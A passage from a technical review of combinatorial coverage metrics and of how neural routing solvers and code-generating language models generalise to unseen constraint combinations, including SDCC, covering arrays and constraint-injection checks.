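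The direction of the comparison also matters. Four of the nine different pairs in the training set are missing from the test, so swapping the two sets gives 4/9, or 0.44. This measures how much of the training material is absent from the test, rather than how much of the test is new.

SDCC records whether a combination occurs but not how often. The pilot study *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that uneven frequencies could raise or lower a model's performance, and that adding data did not necessarily remove the effect. Compound divergence, explained in the section on CFQ, compares frequencies instead.

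Lanus and Freeman describe a case where this kind of comparison matched the results. A classifier trained on aerial images of planes in Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, while one trained on the northern images did no worse on the southern ones. The northern images contained more of the southern images' pairs than vice versa, a difference of 10%. But the two regions can differ in many other ways, so the difference in pairs may not explain the results.

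Removing one interaction from the training data at a time gives stronger evidence. Lanus and Freeman outline an experiment that trains a new model for each removal, keeps the training set the same size, and compares scores on test images with and without the missing interaction. Resolution, biome and time of day affected both false alarms and missed aircraft in satellite images. Season affected only missed aircraft, and the camera's maximum viewing angle affected neither. A coverage figure that weights all these factors equally could therefore be misleading.

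### The experiment with rotated digits

Cody and colleagues tested SDCC on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 images at each of six angles. Because the images were not built from a list of factors, the researchers had to define some:

- the digit itself
- whether it is one of the digits with a closed loop (0, 6, 8 or 9)
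- its average pixel value, in four bands
- its position on a map with 25 regions, which they derived from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images

An image counts as covered if all six of its pairs of values also occur among the upright digits, and as uncovered otherwise.

| Rotation | Overall accuracy | Share of images uncovered | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
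|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.95 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 4% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 45° | 0.44 | 17% | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 60° | 0.27 | 21% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 75° | 0.20 | 25% | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 90° | 0.17 | 32% | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The network did worse on uncovered images than on covered ones at every angle, so new pairs help to identify difficult images. But they explain little of the overall decline, since accuracy on the covered images also fell, from 0.96 to 0.21, although every pair in them was familiar. None of the four factors records the angle, so a digit lying on its side can count as covered.

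The result also depends heavily on the autoencoder map. Rotation barely changes the other factors, and in early experiments Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and errors without the map.

Even with the map, the correlation they report is between accuracy and the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images, which rose steadily from 0 to 0.28 as accuracy fell. The share of the rotated images' pairs missing from training matters most for generalisation, because it measures what is new in the test. It stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 at all six angles and showed no clear trend.

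Cody and colleagues also compared two training sets, one with digits at 15 degrees and one with digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. They tested the resulting networks on 30,000 images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The broader training set reduced the number of uncovered images from 1,337 to 232 and raised accuracy on covered images from 0.75 to 0.85. That set also had 3,000 more images and included one of the test angles, so the gain may not be due to better coverage of pairs.

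### The dispute over coverage

The MNIST paper was partly a reply to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), in which Li, Ma and colleagues criticised an earlier kind of coverage. It measures how many of a network's internal units, or combinations of units, a test set activates. They argued that natural inputs reach only a few of the possible activation patterns, while adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network, are spread throughout them. High-coverage test sets might therefore find many errors simply because the search for such sets favours adversarial inputs. In early experiments with natural inputs, they found no correlation between coverage and the number of errors.

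Cody and colleagues answered that SDCC compares two sets of natural data, so combinations that never occur naturally don't affect it. This is a good defence of SDCC. They also said that their MNIST results "clearly falsify" the earlier finding, but this goes too far, because a correlation between errors and four chosen image features doesn't refute a claim about activity inside a network.

Later evidence on internal coverage has supported the critics. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks* reports that raising neuron coverage produced test sets that detected fewer defects and contained less natural inputs.

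Evidence for SDCC beyond MNIST is mixed. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, tried it with three types of classifier on six datasets, including ones on wine and breast cancer. In all but one case, they found a difference in SDCC between the examples a classifier got right and those it got wrong. But they note that the usefulness of coverage measures varies greatly between datasets.

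Part of that difference may come from the size of the groups. Cody and Freeman measured the share of training combinations missing from each group, because this direction of comparison had correlated more strongly with error. A good classifier makes few errors, so its group of errors is small, and a small group will miss more of the training combinations than a large one. The only case without a clear difference was a classifier with an accuracy of 0.48, where the two groups were almost equal in size.

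### Covering arrays for language models and agents

Researchers have recently begun to use these methods on language models. *Addressing Data Leakage in HumanEval Using Combinatorial Test Design* (2024) turns the tasks in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, into templates and fills them in using combinatorial design, so that new versions of the tasks can replace leaked ones.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applied a covering array to the order of answers in multiple-choice questions. Four answers can appear in 24 orders, but six well-chosen orders contain every possible sequence of three. With those six, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from the early ChatGPT era, changed its answer at least once on 21% of marketing questions and 98% of algebra questions. On the four subjects where the researchers also tried all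 24 orders, testing only the six identified 78% to 100% of the unstable questions. The paper does not compare them with six random orders, which might have done as well. The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same order, so a single test of each combination may not be enough.

A covering array is unnecessary when there are few enough combinations to test them all. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five optional components of a language-model agent. With a small Llama model on 100 questions, the best combination had one component and scored 0.284, compared with 0.210 for all five. Six tests would have covered every pair of on/off settings, but they could easily have missed the best combination.

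*M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) is the most direct test of whether pairwise coverage finds failures. Wan and Wang asked four small open models 1,500 questions about images, using five kinds of image damage and five kinds of typing error, each at four strengths. They ran every question under all 400 (20 × 20) combinations. Each model failed under at least one combination on 21% to 61% of the questions it had answered correctly both in clean form and with each kind of damage or typing error alone.

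Wan and Wang had the complete results, so they could check how many of these vulnerable questions a smaller test set would have found. They treated the kind and strength of each type of damage as four factors. A pairwise covering array for these factors needs only 25 tests. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that different sets of 25 tests exposed.

| Model | Random | Covering array | Strongest damage first | Order learned from other models |
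|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

The covering arrays beat random selection for every model, but even the best of the 64 arrays Wan and Wang tried did worse than starting with the strongest damage. Failures tended to depend on a combination of four factors, namely the kind and strength of the image damage and the kind and strength of the typing error. There are 400 such combinations, and 25 tests contain only 25 of them.

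## Neural routing solvers: training on a few combinations and testing on the rest

Neural routing research uses so few constraints that researchers can test every combination without a covering array, so they mainly have to choose which combinations to train on. A neural routing solver is a network that builds routes directly, one stop at a time, and its appeal is speed. In *ARC*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) timed five such networks at 7 to 16 seconds for 1,000 problems with 100 customers each, compared with 21 minutes for PyVRP, a leading conventional program.

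### The 16 and 48 variants

Every problem in the standard test family has a limit on vehicle capacity. Designers can add any of four other constraints: time windows, open routes, duration limits (a maximum length for each route) and backhauls, where some customers send goods to the depot instead of receiving them. Each of the four is on or off, so there are 2⁴ = 16 variants, including the one with only the capacity limit. Because the variants cover every combination, some are odd problems, such as backhauls with open routes, where vehicles collect goods for the depot but don't have to return there.

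*RouteFinder* (Berto, Hua and colleagues, 2024) extends the family to problems with several depots, where each van returns to the one it left. It also distinguishes strict backhauls, where a van makes all its deliveries before its first pickup, from mixed backhauls, where the order is free. Backhauls can therefore be absent, strict or mixed, and each of the other four constraints can be present or absent, which gives 3 × 2⁴ = 48 variants.

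The word "backhauls" means the mixed version in some papers and the strict version in others, including *ARC*, so their scores on these variants are not comparable.

### One network for every variant

*Multi-Task Learning for Routing Problem with Cross-Problem Zero-Shot Generalization* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first neural solver to handle many of these variants with a single network. Later papers call this solver MTPOMO.

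1. An encoder converts each customer's location, demand, and earliest and latest service times into a list of numbers. It does this once per problem.
2. A decoder chooses the next stop. Besides the encoder's output, it uses an attribute vector with four entries: the van's remaining capacity, the current time, the length of the route so far, and whether routes are open. Entries for inactive constraints hold a default value.
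3. The decoder gives every possible stop a score. A mask changes the score of each forbidden stop to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, and the decoder picks from the others.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the vans have served every customer. A customer with goods to send has a negative demand, so backhauls need no separate entry.

Each constraint comes with a hand-written procedure that updates the attribute vector and lists the stops that would break the rule. For a new combination, the program runs the procedures for the active constraints and merges their lists:

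forbidden stops = stops already visited ∪ stops that exceed the capacity ∪ stops that miss their time window ∪ …

The network learns by trial and error, without solved examples. For each practice problem, it builds many solutions, each starting from a different customer. Training then makes the choices in shorter solutions more likely and those in longer ones less likely. Liu and colleagues use one variant per batch of practice problems. *RouteFinder* mixes variants within a batch by switching constraints on and off at random, to keep any one variant from dominating a training step.

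### What the mask leaves to learn

Because of the mask, even a network with random weights would produce valid routes, as long as the designers ensure the van always has a permitted move. For example, on a square map with sides of length 1, no two points are more than about 1.41 apart, so a duration limit of 3 always lets a van reach any customer and return.

The network must choose well among the permitted stops. Suppose a van can go to a nearby customer whose window opens in an hour or to a more distant one whose window is about to close. Both moves are valid, but going to the nearby customer first may mean an hour's wait and a second van for the distant one. The usual score, the gap in route length, measures how well the network makes such choices. RoutBench instead counts valid solutions, regardless of their length.

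A small gap on a new combination therefore does not show that the network could follow the rules by itself. Malik, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMAide* that masking guarantees valid routes but gives a network no insight into what the constraints mean. They keep the mask and add a language model's representation of the constraints to a network like RouteFinder's. This lowered the gap on 13 of the 16 variants with 50 customers, but the reported reductions are small, such as from 1.29% to 1.18% when capacity is the only constraint.

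It is also hard to tell how much of a score comes from learning, because the mask helps any method. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, always driving to the nearest permitted customer produced routes only about 7% worse than the learned rules did on unfamiliar combinations. Neither *ARC* nor *URS* compares its results with such a simple rule.

### The first tests on unseen combinations

Liu and colleagues trained MTPOMO on five variants, one with only the capacity constraint and four that each add one other constraint. They tested it on these and on six unseen variants with two to four added constraints. The average gap over all eleven was around 5%, compared with over 20% for the existing approach of training on a single problem. That average includes the five training variants, so it understates the difficulty of the unseen ones. As in the tests by Xie and colleagues, every unseen variant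 has more constraints than any training variant.

MVMoE, another solver from 2024, replaces parts of the network with several parallel "experts" and learns which to use for each input. Its training set adds one pair, open routes with time windows, to MTPOMO's five variants, leaving ten of the 16 unseen.

The *URS* paper reports MVMoE's results with 100 customers. By our calculation, its gap averages 2.5% on the six training variants and 5.8% on the ten unseen ones. The variants also differ in difficulty, and the paper does not use the same reference solver for all of them, so the larger gap may not be due only to unfamiliar combinations. MVMoE's gap is 4.90% with time windows but 1.47% with time windows and a duration limit, a combination that was not in training. The gap probably falls because the reference changes from PyVRP to OR-Tools, which found worse routes than PyVRP on the paper's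 larger problems with time windows.

### ARC: the same variants with and without training

Jeong and colleagues trained two versions of each of five kinds of solver, one on all 16 variants and one on only seven, and tested both on the remaining nine. The seven are MVMoE's six training variants plus backhauls with duration limits. This is a better comparison because the test variants and the reference solver are the same for both versions, so they can't explain a difference in the results.

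The table gives our averages over the nine variants, for problems with 50 customers. CaDA is a solver with attention layers designed to account for the active constraints.

| Solver | Gap after training on all 16 | Gap after training on seven | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTPOMO | 2.27% | 5.16% | 2.89 |
| MVMoE | 2.15% | 4.61% | 2.47 |
| RouteFinder | 1.84% | 5.07% | 3.23 |
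| CaDA | 1.81% | 6.74% | 4.93 |
| ARC | 1.66% | 4.08% | 2.42 |

The gap at least doubled for every solver. With 100 customers, ARC's gap on the nine variants rose from 2.80% to 6.42%. On the seven training variants it fell slightly, from 2.94% to 2.84%, so the smaller training set had not produced a generally worse solver.

The ranking also changed when the solvers trained on only some variants, with CaDA falling from second to last. With 100 customers, MTPOMO and MVMoE then had smaller gaps than RouteFinder and CaDA, although their gaps were larger after training on every variant. A benchmark that trained and tested on all 16 variants would have favoured the solvers that generalised worst to new combinations. Part of CaDA's poor average comes from open routes with duration limits, where its gap was 13.6% and varied widely between training runs.

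Jeong and colleagues' split also separates the effect of new combinations from the effect of more constraints better than earlier splits did. The four added constraints form six pairs, of which two occur in training. Each of the nine unseen variants contains at least one new pair, but four of them have only two added constraints, the same number as the largest training variants. On those four, ARC's gap was 2.1 points higher than after training on all 16 variants. The increase was 2.6 points with three added constraints and 3.0 with four. New pairs therefore caused most of the difficulty, and extra constraints increased it slightly. However, RouteFinder and CaDA show no such steady rise, and only one variant has all four added constraints.

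The particular constraints in the new combination mattered more. On the six unseen variants with backhauls, ARC's gap rose by 2.5 to 3.9 points. Without backhauls, it rose by less than 0.7 points on two variants and by 2.5 on the third, open routes with duration limits. MVMoE's gap rose by 1.9 to 4.9 points with backhauls and by 0.5 to 1.3 without. An average over the nine variants doesn't show these differences, and a problem family with fewer backhaul variants would have made every solver look better at generalising.

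### How ARC represents a constraint

ARC extends RouteFinder's network. Its central idea is that adding a constraint should change the network's internal representation in the same way whatever other constraints are present. The encoder's output for a problem x is a sum of two parts:

f(x) = h(x) + m(x)

The first part, h, is meant to capture each constraint by itself, and m to capture how the constraints affect one another. Jeong and colleagues give the example of a duration limit, which matters less on open routes because the van does not have to drive back. For h they want the following to hold:

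h(x + A) − h(x) ≈ h(y + A) − h(y)

Here x and y are two problems without constraint A. For example, x could be the capacity problem, y the same problem with open routes, and A a duration limit. Adding the limit should shift h by the same amount and in the same direction for both. ARC is trained on duration limits and on open routes, but never on both together. If the shift is the same for every problem, the network can still represent the combination correctly.

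To measure a shift, Jeong and colleagues take a practice problem, blank out the data for one constraint, and subtract the h of the blanked problem from the original. They collect these shifts for every constraint in a batch and add a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −log [ exp(s(a, a⁺)/β) ÷ (exp(s(a, a⁺)/β) + Σ exp(s(a, a⁻)/β)) ]

In this formula, a is one shift, a⁺ is a shift for the same constraint in another problem, and the a⁻ are shifts for different constraints. The function s measures similarity, and β controls how strongly differences in similarity count. For example, the penalty is small when two time-window shifts are much more alike than a time-window shift and a backhaul shift. This is a weaker condition than the equation above, which requires shifts for the same constraint to be equal.

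The results suggest that the idea helps mainly on unseen combinations, as it should. ARC's gap on the nine variants is 0.18 points smaller than RouteFinder's after training on all 16, and 0.99 points smaller when the nine are unseen. Some of the gain could come from the extra layers that compute m, which RouteFinder also lacks. But adding layers is not enough, because with four or more, ARC got much worse on unseen combinations while staying just as good on familiar ones. Presumably the larger m could learn the training combinations individually. Giving the penalty too little weight also hurt performance on unseen combinations. Jeong and colleagues chose their settings using only the version trained on all 16 variants, so they did not tune ARC to the unseen ones.

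ARC still did worse than MVMoE on three of the nine variants with 50 customers, and its advantage did not extend to much larger problems. On standard capacity problems with at least 500 customers, its average gap was 12.5%, against 12.3% for RouteFinder. To handle mixed backhauls, a constraint absent from training, Jeong and colleagues added new input layers and trained the network further on 10,000 examples rather than testing it zero-shot.

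### URS and its 99 unseen variants

URS, presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, covers far more problems. It is trained on 11 routing problems and tested on those and 99 others. Its paper objects that no hand-picked list of constraints can cover every variant. The paper also points out that all the problems in earlier test families fit one common form, the capacity problem with time windows. For example, a problem without time windows fits this form if every window is treated as always open.

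This criticism is fair about breadth, though it does not invalidate tests on new combinations. A solver that does well on those tests may be unable to take in other kinds of data, such as travel times in a city with one-way streets, where driving from A to B takes longer than driving back. URS accepts a separate distance for each direction, as well as prizes for visiting customers and linked pairs of pickups and deliveries.

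Most of the increase from 48 to 110 variants comes from one added building block, distances that differ by direction. By our count, 96 of the 110 are RouteFinder's 48 variants used twice, once with equal distances in both directions and once with unequal ones.

The next table groups all 99 unseen variants by what is new about them compared with the 11 training problems, and gives URS's gap for one example of each kind, with 100 customers.

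| What is new | Unseen variants | Example | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the combination | 17 | Mixed backhauls on open routes | 9.35% |
| A duration limit | 16 | Capacity with a duration limit | 0.43% |
| Strict backhauls, sometimes with a duration limit | 16 | Capacity with strict backhauls | 12.95% |
| Several depots, sometimes with either or both of the above | 48 | Capacity with three depots | 15.05% |
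| Random prizes | 2 | A single tour with random prizes | −2.37% |

A negative gap means that URS found better solutions than the reference solver.

Only 17 of the 99 variants therefore test new combinations alone. Another 80 include a constraint that the paper lists separately and that no training problem has under that name. Some of these constraints are not entirely new. Strict backhauls are another version of the mixed backhauls in training, and a length limit already appears in one training problem, in which a single vehicle collects as many prizes as it can within a set distance. Multiple depots, which appear in 48 variants, are the clearest case of a held-out constraint type.

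URS can accept these additions without retraining because it handles them mostly through the mask, though someone still has to write the mask's code. The network receives 13 yes-or-no entries that record which kinds of data a problem has, and none of them represents a duration limit, a strict backhaul order or multiple depots. On an ordinary delivery problem, the rest of the network's input doesn't include a duration limit either. The input is therefore the same for capacity with a duration limit as for capacity alone, except that the mask removes more stops.

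The paper includes a version of URS trained on 22 problems, which allows the same kind of comparison as *ARC*. Three of the added problems only recombine constraints that the original URS was already trained on: mixed backhauls with open routes, with time windows, and with both. On these three, the average gap was 10.7% for the original and 6.9% for the 22-problem version. The original did better on capacity with a duration limit, with a gap of 0.43% compared with 0.65% for the 22-problem version, even though only the latter had trained on that problem.

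An unseen constraint therefore did no measurable harm here, while new combinations of familiar constraints worsened results by almost four points. The opposite would be expected if the network had to learn a constraint to handle it. The mask enforces the duration limit, and the limit may rarely affect which routes are best. On open routes, URS's results are almost the same with and without the limit, which the next section examines.

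Multiple depots are harder because the mask can make each van return to the right depot but gives the network no guidance on how to divide the customers among the depots. URS's gap was 15.05% with three depots and 37.26% when the problem also had time windows. Without time windows, the gap was larger for both MVMoE, at 33.06%, and ReLD-MTL, a newer solver of the same kind, at 18.39%. With time windows, ReLD-MTL's gap was smaller than URS's, at 30.90%.

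Training on a wide range of problems seems to make URS worse on the standard family. On the three backhaul combinations above, MVMoE had an average gap of 8.0%, compared with 10.7% for URS. MVMoE trains on six closely related problems, while URS divides its training among 11 that differ much more. The *URS* paper also retrained RouteFinder and CaDA on its own 11 problems and compared all three on the 48 variants after the same shortened training. URS was best on 32 of them, so it has an advantage when training is equal.

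### Which parts of URS help it generalise

The paper also tests URS with one part removed at a time, on the 11 training problems and on 11 unseen variants from the standard family. This table shows the results of removing each part of the input.

| Input | Gap on training problems | Gap on unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.17% | 8.51% |
| Without positions | 4.65% | 18.12% |
| Without demands, prizes and times | 9.81% | 18.60% |
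| Without labels for depots, pickups, deliveries and route types | 5.43% | 18.60% |

Removing the labels raised the gap by only about one point on the training problems but by ten on the unseen variants. As with CaDA, a good score on familiar problems largely hid poor generalisation. On the training problems, the network can apparently infer the type of stop from other data, but it does this much less well in new combinations.

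Changes to the network had a more even effect across training and unseen problems. URS uses the 13 yes-or-no entries to generate some of its weights, so each kind of problem gets a slightly different network. Without this feature, the gap rose from 2.74% to 4.20% on the training problems and from 7.05% to 8.12% on the unseen ones. These gaps are smaller than those in the table because URS here solved eight or more transformed copies (such as rotations) of each map and kept the best result.

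Information about the current route mattered surprisingly little. Unlike MTPOMO, URS tracks only the remaining load in most delivery problems. Removing the load too raised the average gap on the training problems from 2.74% to 2.97%, but slightly improved the results on both problems with time windows. The paper suggests that tracking the load but not the time may make the network overemphasise capacity.

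The choice of training problems had a large effect. In another experiment, the designers swapped the training problem that combined open routes and time windows for one that combined capacity and a duration limit, keeping the total at 11. Open routes and time windows then each appeared in one training problem, but never together. The gap on open routes with both time windows and mixed backhauls, which was in neither training set, rose from 13.77% to 27.48%. Training on a pair of constraints had therefore halved the gap on a group of three that contained it. The replacement problem brought no benefit, even on capacity with a duration limit, where the version trained on it had a gap of 0.58%, slightly worse than the original's 0.43%.

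## Constraint injection: checking that each constraint is really tested

URS may have gained nothing from training on the duration limit because the limit rarely changes which routes are best. A benchmark can include a constraint in hundreds of problems and still hardly test it. We can check whether a constraint is binding in a cost-minimising problem by removing it and solving the problem again. If the lowest cost falls, the constraint was binding. If the cost stays the same, a program that ignores the constraint still returns the right answer.

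RoutBench's validation code can miss errors in a similar way, because routes can obey a rule by chance. *OptArgus* (2026), which describes a system for finding errors in optimisation programs, gives the example of a program that weakens "exactly two" to "at most two" but still reports the correct best value.

### How often answer-matching misses an error

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, measured this problem by taking 326 correct mathematical models of short planning problems and making faulty versions with one error each. When the error was a deleted constraint, 42% of the 846 faulty models still gave the correct best value. Across eight kinds of error, 23.8% of the 5,545 faulty models did. Because Li and Hai introduced the errors themselves, these figures measure how often answer-matching misses an error, but not how often language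 models make one.

### Constraint injection step by step

*Beyond Objective Equivalence* proposes a stricter check called constraint injection. The checker gives a program a finished set of routes and tests whether the program's constraints allow it. The paper uses this check to train VRPCoder, an 8-billion-parameter language model that turns written routing problems into Gurobi code. For each routing variant, an expert first writes a reference program.

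In a small example, a depot and three customers lie along a straight road. Customer A is 1 km east of the depot, B is 5 km east and C is 2 km west. A wants three parcels, B wants two and C wants four. Each of the two vans holds eight parcels and may drive at most 13 km.

| Plan | Total distance | Longest route | Largest load | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together, C alone | 14 km | 10 km | 5 parcels | Valid and shortest |
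| A and C together, B alone | 16 km | 10 km | 7 parcels | Valid |
| B and C together, A alone | 16 km | 14 km | 6 parcels | Breaks the distance limit |
| All three together | 14 km | 14 km | 9 parcels | Breaks both limits |

Suppose one faulty program omits the distance limit and another wrongly sets the vans' capacity to six parcels. The checker tests each program in three steps.

1. **Compare answers.** The reference program returns 14 km, and so do both faulty programs. Some van has to go 5 km east and back, and some van 2 km west and back, so the answer would be 14 km even without any limits.
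2. **Inject a valid plan.** The checker injects the plan with A and C together. The program with the wrong capacity rejects it because one van carries seven parcels, which exposes the invented constraint. The program without a distance limit accepts the plan, as it should.
3. **Inject a plan that breaks one rule.** The checker injects the plan with B and C together, which breaks only the distance limit. The program without that limit accepts it, which exposes the omission.

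To inject a plan, the checker copies the program's mathematical model, removes the goal of minimising cost and adds constraints that fix which customers follow one another. Gurobi then determines whether any solution remains. For a rule-breaking plan, the checker also requires the same van to serve all the customers on a route. Otherwise Gurobi could sometimes repair the plan by splitting the route between two vans.

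Each rule-breaking plan must break exactly one rule. The plan with all three customers together would be a poor test, because a program that enforced only one of the two limits would still reject it. To test the capacity limit alone, the designer would need a version of the problem with a looser distance limit.

The paper's generator usually builds the valid plan by repeatedly sending a van to the nearest customer it can still serve. It has 12 ways to break a plan, depending on the variant. Five change only the routes, for example by leaving out a customer or creating a loop that never touches the depot. The other seven also adjust the problem's numbers, because a high capacity or distance limit may be hard to exceed. For most of these seven, the generator sets the limit 85% of the way from the valid plan's value to the rule-breaking plan's. In the example, this would give 10 + 0.85 × 4 =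 13.4 km.

### What injection found and what it can miss

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the programs for VRPCoder's training data. Of the 7,347 programs that matched the reference answer, 550 (7.5%) failed injection. Of these, 450 accepted a plan that broke a rule and 100 rejected a valid one. The 7.5% is the share of programs passing answer-matching that turned out to be faulty, whereas Li and Hai's 42% is the share of faulty models that passed answer-matching, so the two figures are not comparable.

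In 268 of the 450 omissions, the program failed to enforce one of two basic rules, that vans visit every customer and that every route connects to the depot. The generator tests these rules in every variant, unlike the optional constraints, which partly explains the high number. Hard time windows came next, with 56 omissions, followed by the order of deliveries and pickups, with 44. Invented constraints mostly concerned distance limits (40) and vehicle capacity (38).

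The true number of faulty programs could be higher. The checker injects one valid plan per problem, so it misses any invented constraint that this plan satisfies. It does not directly test every rule about leaving or returning to the depot, and it leaves soft time windows, which penalise lateness, to the comparison of answers. The paper also warns that breaking one rule at a time may miss errors that arise only when several constraints interact, which is a notable gap for a benchmark of combinations.

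Injection also depends on the expert's reference program, which a benchmark designer can supply but an ordinary user usually lacks. Li and Hai tried to do without one by changing a problem's numbers and checking how the best value responds. For example, raising a budget should never make the best plan worse. Their tests raised no false alarms on the 326 correct models. The tests detected 42.9% of the deleted constraints when given a trusted list of the intended ones, but none without it, because a model with a missing constraint is still consistent with itself.

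Using extreme values does not solve the problem either. Li and Hai also tested an older method that sets a parameter, such as a capacity, to an extremely small or large value and flags the model if the optimal value changes by less than 5%. It wrongly flagged 54.9% of the correct models. Even at an extreme value, a constraint can remain non-binding because another constraint is tighter.

### Using the checks as a training reward

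VRPCoder's training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate the 6,797 programs that passed both answer-matching and injection. It then writes programs of its own, and each one earns a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = 0.2 × (the program builds a valid Gurobi model) + 0.5 × (its answer matches) + 0.3 × (share of injected plans it judges correctly)

The first two brackets are either 0 or 1. In the example with two injected plans, either faulty program would get a reward of 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.85, while a correct one would get 1. Without the injection term, all three would get 0.7. The model writes eight programs per problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely, so it doesn't favour a correct program over a faulty one with the same reward.

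The paper also tried other weights for the last two terms. Accuracy was highest, at 93.0%, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and fell to 90.7% when the two were swapped. Injection therefore seems to work best as a supplement to answer-matching.

### The 21 variants and the results

Two of the 21 variants are basic problems (a single shortest tour and the capacity problem), ten add one module, such as open routes or several depots, and nine add two. The ten modules can form 44 pairs, not counting hard with soft time windows, and the suite covers about a fifth of them. The three held-out variants are open routes with hard time windows, distance limits with hard time windows, and multi-compartment vans with soft time windows.

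The test set has 700 problems, and this table shows the percentage that each model solved on its first attempt.

| Test problems | Number | VRPCoder | VRPCoder without injection | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 training variants | 310 | 96.1% | 94.2% | 95.8% | 70.7% |
| The three held-out variants | 66 | 97.0% | 93.9% | 89.4% | 42.4% |
| Expert-written, from public routing data | 74 | 93.2% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 79.7% |
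| Other published benchmarks | 250 | 88.0% | 80.4% | 96.4% | 58.8% |
| All | 700 | 93.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 64.7% |

VRPCoder did as well on the held-out variants as on the ones it trained on. Gemini and Claude did worse on them, so the held-out variants are probably not easier. These results are good evidence that VRPCoder can combine two familiar constraints, although the same generator produced both sets of problems and none has more than 12 customers.

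Injection's benefit on held-out combinations is less certain. The difference between 93.9% and 97.0% is only two problems out of 66. After only the first stage of training, the difference was five problems (81.8% without injection and 89.4% with it). Of the 28 additional problems that the fully trained model solved with injection, 19 came from other benchmarks, where the descriptions differ more from the training data.

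VRPCoder was weakest on a set of 50 problems from those benchmarks with a single tour and time windows, a variant absent from its training. It solved 74% of them. It solved 84% of 50 problems from the same source with time windows and paired pickups and deliveries, a variant it had trained on.

All these scores come from answer-matching alone, which counts a program as correct if its best value is within 0.001 of the reference. Some of VRPCoder's "correct" programs may therefore omit non-binding constraints. The scores could also understate the benefit of injection, which is designed to prevent errors that answer-matching cannot detect.

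### Are the 16 routing variants really 16 problems?

In the neural routing tests, the mask enforces every constraint, so a solver cannot ignore one. But a constraint that never binds adds nothing new to the problem. Jeong and colleagues point out that the duration limit matters less on open routes, where their results are nearly the same with and without it. With 50 customers, MTPOMO's gap was 3.213% without the limit and 3.233% with it. With 100 customers, ARC's gap was 3.915% without the limit and 3.916% with it.

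A solver can have similar gaps on different problems, so similar gaps do not prove that two problems are the same. With 50 customers, for example, ARC's gap was 1.375% on backhauls with time windows and 1.370% on the duration limit alone.

The reference solver's route lengths are better evidence. Jeong and colleagues follow the method of generating problems from *RouteFinder*, which reports the average total route lengths below for 1,000 problems per variant. Each problem has 50 customers on a square map with sides of length 1.

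| Other constraints | Returning routes, no limit | Returning routes, with limit | Open routes, no limit | Open routes, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.372 | 10.587 | 6.507 | 6.507 |
| Backhauls | 9.687 | 10.186 | 6.898 | 6.899 |
| Time windows | 16.031 | 16.356 | 10.510 | 10.510 |
| Both | 18.292 | 18.361 | 11.669 | 11.668 |

On open routes, the limit changes the average cost by at most 0.001, and the same is true with 100 customers. The figures for returning routes are only a rough guide, because the test customers may differ between variants. For 100 customers with backhauls and time windows, the average cost falls from 29.467 to 29.026 when the limit applies, which could not happen if the solver had found the best routes for the same customers in both cases.

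The generator picks the limit at random between the round trip to the farthest customer and 3, which explains much of this pattern. If the depot is in the centre of the map and the farthest customer is in a corner, the limit is at least 1.41. Fifty customers need about seven vans, so an average route is about 1.5 long if the vans return and 0.9 if they don't. Many returning routes therefore come close to the limit, while open routes usually stay well below it.

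These costs suggest that the 16 variants amount to about 12 distinct problems, because the eight with open routes form four near-identical pairs. Earlier versions of the family may have had only about eight distinct problems. *RouteFinder* reports that the limit in earlier work made "virtually no difference" to the solutions, and sets it differently for that reason.

Even if the average total route length is the same with and without the limit, the limit may still affect some problems. If it added 0.02 to the total for 50 of the 1,000 problems, the average would rise by only 0.001. A direct check would find the best routes for each open-route problem without the limit and measure the longest route. If that route is within the limit, the same set of routes is still the best with the limit, so the limit is not binding. If it is too long, the tester has to solve the problem again with the limit,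 because another set of routes may satisfy it with the same total length. The share of problems whose shortest possible total rises shows how often the limit matters. Constraint injection could not replace this check, because it would only confirm that the mask forbids routes that are too long.

If the check confirmed that the limit hardly ever binds on open routes, the nine unseen variants in the ARC experiment would contain only five new problems. Two of the nine would have essentially the same best routes as variants in the training set, and another four would form two pairs of duplicates.

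The solvers do not always perform equally well on such duplicates. CaDA had a 13.6% gap on open routes with a duration limit, but only a 2.7% gap on open routes alone, which it had trained on. The best routes are almost the same in both cases, so the unfamiliar combination of inputs presumably caused the larger gap.

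## CFQ: measuring how different the unseen combinations are

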